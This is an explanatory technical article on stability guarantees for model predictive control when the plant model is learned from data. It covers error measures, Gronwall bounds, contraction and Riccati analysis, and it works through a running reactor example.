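# Stability guarantees for model predictive control with learned dynamics

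## Controlling a system by planning with a learned model

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a physical system by planning ahead and replanning often. A computer uses a mathematical model of the system to search for inputs that would bring it to a target while minimising a cost function over a limited period ahead. It applies only the beginning of that plan, measures the system, and plans again. Engineers also call the method receding-horizon control, because the end of the plan moves forward with each new measurement. Veldman and Zuazua (2022), in *Local Stability and Convergence of Unconstrained Model Predictive Control*, name two main advantages: repeated measurement makes the method robust to disturbances and modelling errors, and the method can handle nonlinear systems with limits on states and inputs, such as a valve that opens only so far.

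Veldman and Zuazua trace model predictive control (MPC) to a classic textbook by Lee and Markus, who proposed measuring the state, computing a control very rapidly, using its first portion for a short time and then repeating the process. Few could compute fast enough at the time, and industry adopted the method only from the late 1970s. Nikolaou writes in *Model Predictive Controllers* that successful installations preceded a rigorous stability proof for constrained MPC by almost two decades.

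More recently, control engineers have begun to use machine learning to obtain the model. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) counts 182 papers in one control conference's sessions on learning since 2016. A model fitted to data is never exact, but the stability proofs that theorists eventually developed for MPC mostly assumed an exact one.

### One cycle of planning

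The plant is the real system under control. Its state x (such as positions and speeds, or temperatures) changes according to dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is the input that the controller chooses. The model f̂ approximates f, and the controller plans as if dx/dt = f̂(x, u). Many papers work in discrete time instead, where x⁺ = f(x, u) is the state one sampling step later. The target is the origin, x = 0, where the plant can rest without any input because f(0, 0) = 0. Measuring x and u as deviations from another resting point makes that point the origin, so this choice of target loses no generality.

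A system with a single state variable will serve as the running example:

dx/dt = x + u, with cost ∫ (x² + u²) dt.

For example, x could be the excess temperature of a reactor whose reaction speeds up as it warms, and u the heating or, when negative, cooling. The term x² penalises distance from the target, and u² penalises control effort. With u = 0, the deviation grows as e^t, so it doubles every 0.69 time units.

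Suppose the reactor starts at x = 1. The prediction horizon T, the length of time each plan covers, is 2 time units, and the control interval τ, the time between measurements, is 0.1. One cycle then runs as follows.

1. Measure the state: x = 1.
2. Find the input over the next 2 time units that gives the lowest cost on the model. The best plan starts at u ≈ −2.36 and fades to zero at the end of the horizon, where effort no longer has time to pay for itself.
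3. Apply the first 0.1 time units of the plan to the plant and discard the rest. If the model is right, x falls to about 0.87.
4. Measure again. The plant may really be at 0.89, in which case the next plan starts from 0.89 and reaches to time 2.1.

The fourth step supplies the feedback. Without it, the controller would follow its first plan to the end, and that discrepancy of 0.02 would grow more than sevenfold over 2 time units because this plant amplifies every deviation. But replanning corrects for errors only after they have happened, and each correction relies on the same imperfect model. For example, the algorithm in *Data-driven Model Predictive Control* (Schimperna, Worthmann and colleagues, 2025) runs every optimisation on a model built from data and applies the first input of each plan to the plant without adjusting for the model's error. Control engineers call this a nominal, or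 certainty-equivalence, controller.

### Models fitted to data

A state-space model is a rule that gives the change of the state from the present state and input. In a learned model, an optimiser has tuned the rule's parameters to fit recorded data. The simplest case is linear, x⁺ = Âx + B̂u. Schoellig and colleagues describe how to choose the matrices Â and B̂ by least squares, which minimises the summed squared error of the one-step predictions and has a closed-form solution. For nonlinear systems, they add a learned part, which may be a neural network, to a known part taken from physics. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the same kind of one-step error.

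One-step fitting is fast because a computer can process all time steps in parallel, but it handles noise poorly, since each prediction starts from a measured value and measurement noise therefore enters the model's input as well as its target. Forgione and Piga (2019), in *Model structures and fitting criteria for system identification with neural networks*, got biased models when they fitted noisy data this way. Simulating the model over the whole recording and comparing the result with the measured trajectory avoids the bias but takes far more computation. As a compromise, Forgione and Piga simulate many short pieces of the recording at once. They treat the starting state of each piece as an additional unknown and add a penalty that keeps those states consistent with the model.

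A neural ODE applies the same idea in continuous time. It is an ordinary differential equation (ODE) whose right-hand side is a neural network. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced the name and started from residual networks, in which each layer adds a small correction to its input. Such a layer resembles one step of Euler's method for solving a differential equation. Adding layers and shrinking the steps leads, in the limit, to dh/dt = f(h, t, θ), where θ is the network's parameters. A standard numerical solver computes the output. To train the network, Chen and colleagues solve a second differential equation backwards in time, which yields the gradient of the error with respect to θ without storing the solver's intermediate steps.

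Control needs an input, so the equation becomes dx/dt = f̂(x, u), with a network for f̂. Forgione and Piga (2020), in *Continuous-time system identification with neural networks*, fit such models by simulating them and reducing the squared distance to the measurements. They also give a faster method that skips simulation by treating the states at all sampling times as unknowns and penalising neighbouring states that violate the solver's step formula. Physical knowledge can shape the network. For two water tanks, one draining into the other, they let the upper tank's level depend only on itself and the pump, because the lower tank cannot affect it.

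In an early precursor to this approach, *Identification of Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, Farber, Lapedes and colleagues embedded a small network in a numerical integrator in the early 1990s. They trained it on 240 points from a Van der Pol oscillator, a textbook system that settles into a repeating cycle. All the points lay on that cycle. The trained network reproduced the cycle and also had an unstable resting point inside it, where there was no training data.

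Current work often makes the equation linear in the input, dx/dt = f̂(x) + Ĝ(x)u, with networks for both f̂ and Ĝ. *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs* (2026) adopts this form so that standard tools of control theory apply, and tests it on a simple electrical circuit. *Integrating a one-dimensional convolutional neural network with nonlinear model predictive control* (2026) uses a network of the same form as the MPC model for slug flow, the alternation of liquid plugs and gas pockets in a pipe. In closed loop with the learned dynamics, the controller reached a set point of 0.5 after about 1,518 seconds and stayed there. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) instead keeps a physical model and uses the network only for what that model leaves out. Neural ODEs can also generate the control input for systems whose dynamics are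 known, as in Böttcher's *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025), whereas here they model the plant and an optimiser chooses the input.

None of these fitting methods guarantees its result. Forgione and Piga note that gradient descent may miss the best parameters, which rules out a formal proof of convergence, though they say this seldom matters much in practice. They judge a finished model by its average error on recordings held back from training. A stability proof needs a stronger condition, a bound on the error at every state and input that the controller may reach.

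### What counts as stable

Stability has several grades, and the difference matters when the model is wrong. The target is stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Schoellig and colleagues express both conditions in one inequality, |x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t), where β grows with the initial distance and shrinks to zero over time. The definition is usually local, meaning that it applies only to starting points in some region around the target, called the region of attraction.

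Exponential stability also sets a minimum speed of convergence by requiring |x(t)| ≤ M e^(−μt) |x(0)|, where μ > 0 is the decay rate and M ≥ 1 allows for a temporary overshoot. In the running example, a controller with a long horizon that replans almost continuously closely approximates the feedback u = −(1 + √2)x ≈ −2.41x, where 1 + √2 is the solution of a Riccati equation. The controlled system is then dx/dt = −1.41x, so M = 1 and μ = 1.41, and the deviation halves every 0.49 time units.

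Practical stability is a weaker guarantee, under which the state only reaches a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on the model error. Schimperna and colleagues report that when MPC uses an inexact model, the tracking error typically falls to a threshold, usually proportional to the approximation error, and stagnates there.

Input-to-state stability describes how the leftover deviation depends on its cause. Let a disturbance w act on the plant. The system is input-to-state stable if

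|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |w| so far),

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The influence of the starting point dies out, and a bounded disturbance causes a bounded deviation. If a constant w = 0.1 enters the example, so that dx/dt = −1.41x + 0.1, the state settles at 0.07 instead of 0. Model error fits the definition, because one can write the plant as the model plus a disturbance w = f(x, u) − f̂(x, u). Unlike a gust of wind, though, this w depends on the state and on the controller's own choices. If it shrinks fast enough as the state approaches the target, the leftover deviation can vanish too.

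### Why falling cost proves stability

Nearly every stability proof for MPC uses a method developed by Aleksandr Lyapunov, which avoids having to check infinitely many trajectories one at a time. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive at every other state, and it decreases along every trajectory. The energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction behaves this way. If V keeps decreasing by an amount that depends on the distance from the target, the state must converge to the target.

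When V behaves like a squared distance, the argument also gives the decay rate. Suppose c₁|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂|x|² and dV/dt ≤ −c₃|x|². Since |x|² ≥ V/c₂, V decays at least as fast as e^(−(c₃/c₂)t). Taking square roots gives exponential stability with μ = c₃/(2c₂) and M = √(c₂/c₁).

Finding a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear system is usually hard, but optimal control supplies a natural candidate. Let V∞(x) be the value function over an infinite horizon, meaning the lowest total cost of bringing the system from x to the target. In discrete time, let ℓ(x, u) be the cost of one step. Bellman's principle of optimality, as *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) applies it, yields

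V∞(f(x, u*)) = V∞(x) − ℓ(x, u*),

where u* is the optimal input. It is the arithmetic of a journey. If the cheapest route from here costs 10 and the first leg costs 3, the rest costs 7. As long as every step away from the target costs something, V∞ falls at every step.

In the running example, V∞(x) = 2.41x², which falls at the rate x² + u² = 6.83x² along the optimally controlled trajectory. The formula above gives μ = 6.83/(2 × 2.41) = 1.41, which matches the decay rate found earlier.

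An infinite-horizon plan is out of reach for most nonlinear systems, so MPC uses a finite horizon, and the stability argument no longer holds. *Stability of Constrained Adaptive Model Predictive Control Algorithms* (2011) notes that shortening the horizon does not in general preserve stability. After each step, the new plan includes a stretch of time beyond the end of the old one, and this stretch may add more cost than the completed step removed. In the example, this failure occurs even with a perfect model and almost continuous replanning. A horizon of T = 0.5 gives the feedback u = −0.76x, which is too weak to offset the growth, so the state diverges. Control effort mostly reduces costs that fall after the end of the plan, so the optimiser applies too little of it. The state converges only if the horizon exceeds about 0.62. The decay rate is 0.69 at T = 1 and 1.36 at T = 2, close to the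 optimal 1.41.

### Two classical repairs

The older repair adds something at the end of the plan. A terminal cost F charges for the state in which the plan ends, and a terminal constraint requires that state to lie in a set X_f around the target. The designer has to find a local controller κ that keeps the state inside X_f and satisfies

F(f(x, κ(x))) − F(x) ≤ −ℓ(x, κ(x)).

The inequality requires F to fall by at least the cost of each step under κ. At the next measurement, the old plan can be patched by dropping the step already applied and appending one step of κ. The patched plan meets all the constraints, so the planning problem still has a solution, a property known as recursive feasibility. By the inequality, the appended step costs no more than the resulting drop in F. The total cost of the patched plan is therefore lower than that of the old plan by at least the cost of the step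 already applied, and the new optimal plan costs no more than the patched one. So the finite-horizon value function V_N, where N is the number of steps in each plan, is a Lyapunov function.

*Adaptive Horizon Model Predictive Control and Al'brekht's Method* (2019) notes that the ideal terminal cost is V∞ itself. The short plan then has the same cost as the infinite one. The paper considers the practical benefit of a terminal cost more important than the theoretical one, because a terminal cost usually permits a shorter horizon, which leaves fewer variables to optimise between measurements. The simplest choice is to require every plan to end exactly at the target. This stabilises the example for any horizon, but at T = 0.1 it produces the feedback u = −11.1x and a total cost two and a half times the optimum. *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* (2021) warns that terminal costs that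 are too large can have the same effect.

Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) write in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* that suitable terminal ingredients are often difficult to design for nonlinear systems, and that simplifying assumptions can make them overly conservative. A terminal constraint also generally shrinks the region of attraction, because the plan must reach X_f within the prediction horizon.

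The other repair is to leave the end of the plan unconstrained and use a longer horizon. If the total cost of reaching the target from any state is at most a fixed multiple of the first step's cost, a long optimal plan must come close to the target at some point, because otherwise its total cost would exceed that bound. The next plan then adds little cost at its far end, so V_N still falls at each step by at least a fraction α of that step's cost. This inequality comes from relaxed dynamic programming.

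How long is long enough? Schurig, Ohlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs*, give an explicit answer for networks that route goods to a destination. If the optimal cost over any horizon is at most γ times the lowest possible cost of one step from the present state, then

N > 2 + ln(γ − 1) / (ln γ − ln(γ − 1))

steps are enough. For γ = 5 that means 9 steps, and for γ = 10 it means 23. The minimum horizon secures stability and little else: with γ = 5 and N = 9 the guarantee allows a total cost about five times the optimum, whereas N = 20 brings the bound to within about 6 per cent. Schurig and colleagues stress that such computable bounds are generally not available for broader classes of constrained systems. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that MPC without a terminal cost,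 or with a badly chosen one, may need an excessively long horizon.

Perez and colleagues combine the two repairs by extending the plan with a tail of extra steps and multiplying the tail's cost by a weight λ. When λ is at least 1/α, the weighted tail acts as a terminal cost near the target, which removes the need to design a local controller. Raising λ enlarges the region in which the proof holds.

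### The plant does not follow the model

Both repairs guarantee that V falls along the trajectory that the controller predicts. The plant follows that trajectory if the model is exact. With a learned model it does not, and the difference can make the system unstable. Suppose the cooling in the running example is only 40 per cent as strong as the model assumes, so the plant is dx/dt = x + 0.4u. The controller still computes u = −2.41x, and the model still predicts that the deviation will halve every 0.49 time units. But the plant follows dx/dt = 0.03x, so the reactor is slightly hotter at each measurement, even though every plan ends near the target.

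The change in V on the plant splits into two parts:

V(f(x, u)) − V(x) = [V(f̂(x, u)) − V(x)] + [V(f(x, u)) − V(f̂(x, u))].

The first bracket is the fall in cost on the model, which the classical proofs guarantee. The second is the effect of model error, which matters because the real state moves according to the plant. If this effect is too large, the state may no longer settle at its target. *Exponential stability of data-driven nonlinear MPC based on input/output models* (2026) establishes the decrease for the model, then shows that it carries over to the plant if the error is small enough.

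## Measuring model error and how it grows along a prediction

Whether the model error w(x, u) = f(x, u) − f̂(x, u) is small enough depends on how one measures it, because a model can be accurate by one measure and badly wrong by another.

### Five measures of error

The average test error is the mean or root mean square of |w| over the held-back recordings. It measures error only where the test data lie, and nothing keeps an optimiser's plans near those states. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the result model exploitation: the more an agent plans inside a flawed model, the more it may exploit the flaws. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, are motivated by the same concern, that a planner will pick trajectories that look good on the model but that the real robot cannot follow.

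A uniform error bound is stricter and requires |w(x, u)| ≤ ε at every state and input in a stated region. A proportional error bound requires |w(x, u)| ≤ c(|x| + |u|), so the model must be exact at the target. The Lipschitz constant of w, written L_w, limits how quickly the error can change between neighbouring states and inputs. Parameter error is the distance between the fitted and true parameters, where true parameters exist.

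The running example shows how much these numbers can differ. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = x + u + w(x), the model omits w, and the region of interest is |x| ≤ 1.

| Error w(x) | Root mean square | Uniform bound ε | Proportional constant c | L_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | none | 0 |
| 0.05x | 0.029 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 sin(100x) | 0.035 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 for x between 0.300 and 0.301, otherwise 0 | 0.011 | 0.5 | 1.7 | none |

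The narrow spike in the last row has the lowest average error but harms the control most. Under the feedback u = −2.41x, a state that starts at 1 moves towards the target at speed 1.41x, which is 0.42 at x = 0.3. The spike adds 0.5 in the opposite direction, so the state stops at 0.301 and stays there. A test set of 1,000 random points would more likely than not contain no point from the spike's interval.

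On a bounded region, a proportional bound implies a uniform one, because |x| + |u| is bounded there. If the model is exact at the target, L_w is also a proportional constant, since |w(x, u)| = |w(x, u) − w(0, 0)| ≤ L_w(|x| + |u|). Even if the model is not exact at the target, L_w limits how much the error can grow away from a training point. If the error at that point is e, then at distance d it is at most e + L_w d. With e = 0.01 and L_w = 0.5, the error at distance 0.1 is at most 0.06. Chou and colleagues take the smallest such bound over all training points and let the robot plan only within a fixed distance of the data.

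For a linear model, parameter error gives a proportional bound on w, because w = (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u. Parameter error means little for a neural network, because swapping two hidden neurons together with their connections changes the list of weights but not the function. *Structure-Preserving Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Stiff Systems* (2025) takes an intermediate approach by splitting the model into a linear and a nonlinear operator and measuring how far each is from its true counterpart. These distances, multiplied by the size of the state, bound w.

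Accurate trajectories do not guarantee an accurate f̂. Tian, Ganapathysubramanian and Liu (2023), in *Data-Driven Optimal Control with Neural Network Modeling of Gradient Flows*, prove two bounds for a neural ODE fitted to states sampled at spacing Δt. If J is the remaining training loss, a sum of squared distances, the trajectory error is at most C₁(√J + Δt²). The error in the rate of change at the sampled states is at most C₂(√J/Δt + Δt). The second bound divides √J by Δt because a small gap that opens over a short time requires a larger difference in rates of change. If the gap between two trajectories grows from zero to 0.001 over a sampling interval of 0.01, their rates of change differ by 0.1 on average.

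### From error bounds to grades of stability

A uniform bound normally gives only practical stability, because it permits a constant error. In the first row of the table, the unmodelled push of 0.05 acts like the constant disturbance in the previous section, so under u = −2.414x the plant settles at 0.05/1.414 ≈ 0.035.

The Lyapunov function x² shows the same thing for any error of size at most ε:

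d(x²)/dt = 2x(−1.414x + w) ≤ −2|x|(1.414|x| − ε).

The right-hand side is negative only while |x| > ε/1.414. Closer to the origin, the bound does not rule out the error holding the state where it is. The state may still converge, as it does for w = 0.05x, which satisfies the same uniform bound, but a proof that uses only ε cannot establish this.

With a proportional bound the error shrinks along with the state. Since |u| = 2.414|x|, the bound becomes |w| ≤ 3.414c|x|, and

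d(x²)/dt ≤ −2(1.414 − 3.414c)x².

If c < 0.414, this is negative everywhere except at the target, and the state converges exponentially at a rate of at least 1.414 − 3.414c, or 1.07 for c = 0.1. So the model must be exact at the target, and c must also be small compared with the controller's margin. The weak cooling in the previous section failed because the error, 0.6|u| = 1.449|x|, was slightly more than the feedback could compensate for.

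A proportional bound can greatly overstate the error far from the target, so Schimperna and colleagues assume both a proportional and a uniform bound and use the uniform one for large states.

### The Gronwall inequality

These calculations concern the controlled plant. When the controller computes a plan, however, all it has is a prediction, and the error in that prediction accumulates over the horizon. The Gronwall inequality limits the accumulation. It turns a bound that contains the unknown quantity on both sides into an explicit one. Suppose a continuous function φ satisfies

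φ(t) ≤ a + K ∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds, with K ≥ 0.

Then φ(t) ≤ a e^(Kt). To prove this, let R(t) be the right-hand side of the assumed inequality. Its derivative is Kφ(t), which is at most KR(t). The derivative of R(t)e^(−Kt) is therefore at most zero, so this product never exceeds its starting value a. Hence φ(t) ≤ R(t) ≤ a e^(Kt).

To apply the inequality, start the plant and the model at the same state and give them the same input. Let e(t) = |x(t) − x̂(t)| be the distance between the real and the predicted state. Each state is the integral of its rate of change. Subtracting one from the other, and both adding and subtracting f(x̂, u), gives

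x(t) − x̂(t) = ∫₀ᵗ [f(x, u) − f(x̂, u)] ds + ∫₀ᵗ [f(x̂, u) − f̂(x̂, u)] ds.

The first integrand is at most L_f e(s), because the same dynamics act on two different states. The second is the model error, at most ε. Therefore

e(t) ≤ εt + L_f ∫₀ᵗ e(s) ds.

Adding ε/L_f to both sides produces exactly the form that Gronwall's inequality requires, with φ = e + ε/L_f and a = ε/L_f. The result is

|x(t) − x̂(t)| ≤ ε(e^(L_f t) − 1)/L_f.

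With ε = 0.01 and L_f = 2, the bound is 0.032 at t = 1 and about 110 at t = 5.

Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026), in *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, derive the same bound for neural ODEs but add and subtract f̂(x) instead. The Lipschitz constant is then the model's, and the error bound must hold along the plant's trajectory instead of the predicted one. One could in principle compute the model's constant from its weights, but they cite a proof that exact computation is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, which means that no efficient general method is known.

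A more general version appears in *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022). It allows different starting states and an error bound ε(s) that varies over time. With L as the Lipschitz constant,

|x(t) − x̂(t)| ≤ e^(Lt) |x(0) − x̂(0)| + ∫₀ᵗ e^(L(t−s)) ε(s) ds.

Errors early in a prediction contribute more to the bound because they have longer to grow. For L = 2 and a prediction of one time unit, an error during the first tenth contributes six times as much as an equal error during the last tenth.

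In discrete time the argument is shorter. Here L_f is the largest factor by which a single step can magnify a gap. Each step therefore gives e_(k+1) ≤ L_f e_k + ε, and starting from e₀ = 0, induction yields

e_N ≤ ε(1 + L_f + … + L_f^(N−1)) = ε(L_f^N − 1)/(L_f − 1).

This is the discrete Gronwall inequality with zero initial error. A nonzero initial error e₀ would add L_f^N e₀ to the bound. With ε = 0.01 and L_f = 1.2, the bound is 1.87 after 20 steps. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves the same bound for world models, which are networks that predict in a compressed internal representation, and concludes that training for one-step accuracy controls planning quality only indirectly.

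Schimperna and colleagues need the predicted trajectories to stay in the region where they have bounded w. That region must therefore extend beyond the plant's operating region by the full accumulated error, which would be 1.87 on every side in the example. If the margin is fixed, a longer horizon requires a more accurate model.

### Real growth and artefacts of the constant

In the running example, the error grows as fast as predicted. If the plant is dx/dt = x + u + 0.01 and the model omits the constant 0.01, the gap e between them obeys de/dt = e + 0.01. The gap equals 0.01(exp(t) − 1), which is exactly the Gronwall bound, and reaches about 1.5 at t = 5. No proof can give a tighter bound here, because an unstable plant amplifies small discrepancies.

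Changing one sign gives the plant dx/dt = −x + u + 0.01, which has the same Lipschitz constant, 1, and so the same bound. But its gap obeys de/dt = −e + 0.01 and never exceeds 0.01. The bound is the same because the Lipschitz constant measures how strongly the dynamics respond to a difference between two states, but not whether the response widens or closes the gap. Using a single worst-case constant over a whole region loosens the bound further. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) gives the example of a constant of 5 over two time units, which multiplies the bound by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and makes it practically useless. It proposes enclosing the solution on a short interval, estimating the constants only inside that enclosure, and then repeating this on the next interval.

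A one-sided Lipschitz constant keeps the sign. It is a number b such that

(x − y)ᵀ(f(x, u) − f(y, u)) ≤ b|x − y|²

for all x, y and u in the region. The left-hand side picks out the part of the response that points along the gap, which is the only part that changes the gap's length. The constant may be positive, zero or negative, and *Design of Nonlinear State Observers for One-Sided Lipschitz Systems* (2013) notes that it is usually much smaller than the ordinary one. For a drag force −x³, no ordinary constant works on the whole line, because the slope has no limit, yet b = 0 does.

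For smooth dynamics on a convex region, b is the largest logarithmic norm of the Jacobian over that region. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to x. For Euclidean distance, the logarithmic norm of a matrix J is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2, a formula listed in *Symbolic dynamics for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDE on the line* (2017). *Modeling collective behaviors* (2018) explains that the logarithmic norm has an advantage over an ordinary matrix norm because it distinguishes forward from reverse time.

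The error bound follows as before. Differentiating half of e² and using both inequalities gives de/dt ≤ be + ε. The integral form of Gronwall's inequality needs K ≥ 0, but the differential form, as in *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023), allows a rate of either sign. To prove it, multiply by e^(−bt) and integrate. The result is

e(t) ≤ ε(e^(bt) − 1)/b, or εt if b = 0.

The table compares the two bounds for ε = 0.01 at t = 5.

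| Plant | L_f | b | Bound from L_f | Bound from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = x + u | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| dx/dt = −x + u | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.0099 |
| Frictionless oscillator, 2 radians per time unit | 2 | 0 | 110 | 0.05 |
| dx/dt = −10x + u | 10 | −10 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.001 |

In the last row the ordinary bound is at its worst for the plant that corrects errors fastest.

### Contraction and incremental stability

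When b is negative, any two trajectories under the same input approach each other exponentially, wherever they start. Control theorists call such a system contracting. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, state the consequence for two trajectories with different inputs. If the contraction rate is r = −b and ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the input, then

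|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ e^(−rt) |x(0) − y(0)| + (ℓ/r)(1 − e^(−rt)) × (largest input difference so far).

This property is a form of incremental input-to-state stability, which compares any two trajectories rather than a trajectory with the target. We need this version to compare a prediction with the real trajectory. Treating the model error as an added input, with ℓ = 1, gives the bound above.

Whether a system contracts can depend on how distance is measured. For example, in the system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂, every trajectory decays to zero, yet b = 4 in Euclidean distance because a difference in x₂ can first produce a much larger difference in x₁. For ε = 0.01, the bound at t = 5 exceeds a million. Multiplying differences in x₂ by 10 when computing distance lowers b to −0.5. In this new distance, the same model error can be as large as 0.1, but the prediction stays within 0.2 of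 the true trajectory for all time. Every stable linear system is contracting under a suitable choice of distance. For nonlinear systems, the weighting may have to vary with the state, and Davydov and Bullo note that many practical systems contract only in some region. The bound then applies only to trajectories that cannot leave a convex set inside that region.

No change of distance helps the unstable reactor of the running example, but feedback does. If the prediction includes the feedback, so that u = −2.414x + v and the optimiser chooses v, the gap contracts at rate 1.414, and an error of 0.01 leaves at most 0.007. Chou and colleagues learn such a feedback for nonlinear robots, together with the distance in which it contracts. They also take into account that a robot which strays from its plan meets a different model error. In the simplest case, with contraction rate r, feedback gain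 k and error ε along the plan,

de/dt ≤ −re + L_w(1 + k)e + ε.

The gap stays bounded only if r > L_w(1 + k). For the reactor, this means L_w < 0.414, the threshold found earlier for the proportional constant.

### Training for long predictions

The exponent in the Gronwall bound suggests that a model with a good one-step fit can still give useless long predictions. Janvier and colleagues observed this when they trained neural ODEs on the two-body problem, in which one body orbits another, using data from 8 seconds of motion. One network learned from pieces of two time steps and another from pieces of five, with each step lasting 0.01 seconds. Over 100 seconds, the first had a trajectory error of 4.9 × 10¹⁵ and the second 0.017, even though the first had a slightly smaller error in the rate of change. However, the first network's Jacobian was less accurate. The Jacobian of w is the local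 counterpart of L_w, so in this experiment the model whose error changed more slowly with the state predicted better. Adding a penalty on the Jacobian error, computed from the true equations, reduced the first network's trajectory error to 0.010. A version for unknown dynamics, which estimates the derivatives from neighbouring measurements, still left an error of 264.

Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, explain the effect by expanding two Euler steps of length h from a common starting state. The gap is approximately

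2hw + h²(J_w f + J_f̂ w),

where J_w and J_f̂ are the Jacobians of the error and of the model. Fitting the rate of change alone reduces w but leaves J_w free, so the error may grow quickly as soon as the state moves. Simply making the model smoother is no substitute. A small Lipschitz constant lowers the exponent, but it also restricts which dynamics the network can represent and so may raise ε. In their test on a rotating rigid body, a penalty on the size of the model's Jacobian performed worst. Matching the plant's acceleration gave the lowest trajectory error and beat even training on longer pieces.

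Another option is to fit a separate predictor for each step of the horizon instead of iterating one model. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for stable linear systems with noise. When sensors measure the full state, iterating a one-step model gives the lowest prediction error for large data sets, because the separate predictors have many more parameters to fit. When sensors measure only part of the state, the one-step model has a systematic bias, which the separate predictors can reduce considerably. So the choice depends on whether the model's form can represent the plant, and compounding error alone does not justify giving up one-step models.

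### Networks that contract by design

A network can also be built to be contracting. The survey by Schoellig and colleagues lists several such families, including contracting neural ODEs and recurrent equilibrium networks. *Statistical Learning of Contractive Dynamical Representations for Composite Adaptive Control* (2026) gives a simple construction in which the network outputs a matrix A = S + K that drives an internal state. S is −βI minus positive semidefinite terms, and K is skew-symmetric (Kᵀ = −K). K cancels in (A + Aᵀ)/2, so it can rotate the gap between two internal states but not lengthen it. Every such gap therefore shrinks at a rate of at least β, whatever the trained weights are.

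For recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step, researchers have derived conditions on the weights. Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, reduce the question to a two-by-two matrix whose entries come from the sizes of the weights. If its eigenvalues are all smaller than 1 in magnitude, the network is incrementally input-to-state stable. An engineer can check this after training or enforce it during training, either as a constraint or as a penalty. Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear MPC design for incrementally ISS systems with application to GRU networks*, compute explicit constants for a related type of network, the gated recurrent unit. Under a common input, two trajectories satisfy

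|x_k − y_k| ≤ M q^k |x₀ − y₀|, with M = √n and q < 1,

where n is the number of internal states and q depends on the weights.

These constants limit the effect of model error at every horizon. Each step adds a discrepancy of at most ε between plant and model, measured in the same state variables. That discrepancy then becomes a gap between two trajectories of the model and shrinks like M q^k. Summing over all steps gives a total of at most Mε/(1 − q). For ε = 0.01, n = 25 and q = 0.9, the bound is 0.5, which is loose but does not grow with time. It assumes that the plant stays in the region where the network has the property. The stability proofs for both controller designs do not account for model error, because they treat the trained network as the plant.

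Pouladi (2026), in *Learning Stable Controlled Dynamical Systems via Input-Contraction Neural Differential Models*, trains a neural ODE together with a state-dependent distance and penalises violations of contraction. On the Duffing oscillator, a mass on a nonlinear spring, the mean squared error of a standard neural ODE rose from 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ after one step to 0.19 after 200. The error of Pouladi's model rose from 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.001. The theorem requires the penalty to be zero at every state and input, but training evaluates it only at sampled points, so the low errors are experimental results that the theorem does not guarantee.

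Pouladi also reports low errors on the Van der Pol oscillator, but an accurate model of this system could not satisfy the theorem everywhere. Without an input, the oscillator's trajectories move away from the unstable resting point inside its cycle, whereas a contracting model's trajectories must move closer together. The same conflict arises for any plant that is unstable without control, including the reactor. Janvier and Meunier raise a similar objection for chaotic systems, which never reach a steady state.

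Contraction of one component does not always extend to the whole loop. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and Megretski (2025) combine contracting networks with feedback control and find that the closed loop can lose incremental stability under outside disturbances when the plant is nonlinear and sensors measure only part of its state.

### Measurement restarts the growth

Each new measurement resets the gap between prediction and plant to zero. With ε = 0.01, L_f = 2 and a control interval of 0.1 time units, the bound on the gap at the next measurement is 0.0011, compared with 110 for a prediction over 5 time units. But the optimiser chooses its input based on the whole plan, and with a horizon of 2 time units the bound at the end of each plan is 0.27.

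Restarting the prediction also does not remove the deviation that model error has already caused in the plant. In the running example with the constant push of 0.05, each control interval of 0.1 adds 0.0053 to the deviation from the target, while a long-horizon plan removes 13 per cent of the existing deviation. The deviation settles at 0.040, slightly above the 0.035 reached with continuous feedback, because the plan is not updated between measurements. With a control interval of 1, it settles at 0.11.

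## How Riccati equations turn model error into a decay rate

Whether the deviations caused by model error die out depends on the whole feedback loop. The error changes the state, the measured state changes the next plan, and that plan changes the state again. A proof therefore has to account for how the optimiser responds to the state, and for most models no formula gives that response. A linear model with a quadratic cost and no constraints is an exception, because a Riccati equation then yields the optimal plan. Veldman and Zuazua use this to analyse a nonlinear plant whose controller plans with a linear model. They start from the decay rate of an ideal controller and subtract one term each for the short horizon, the model error and the delay between measurements.

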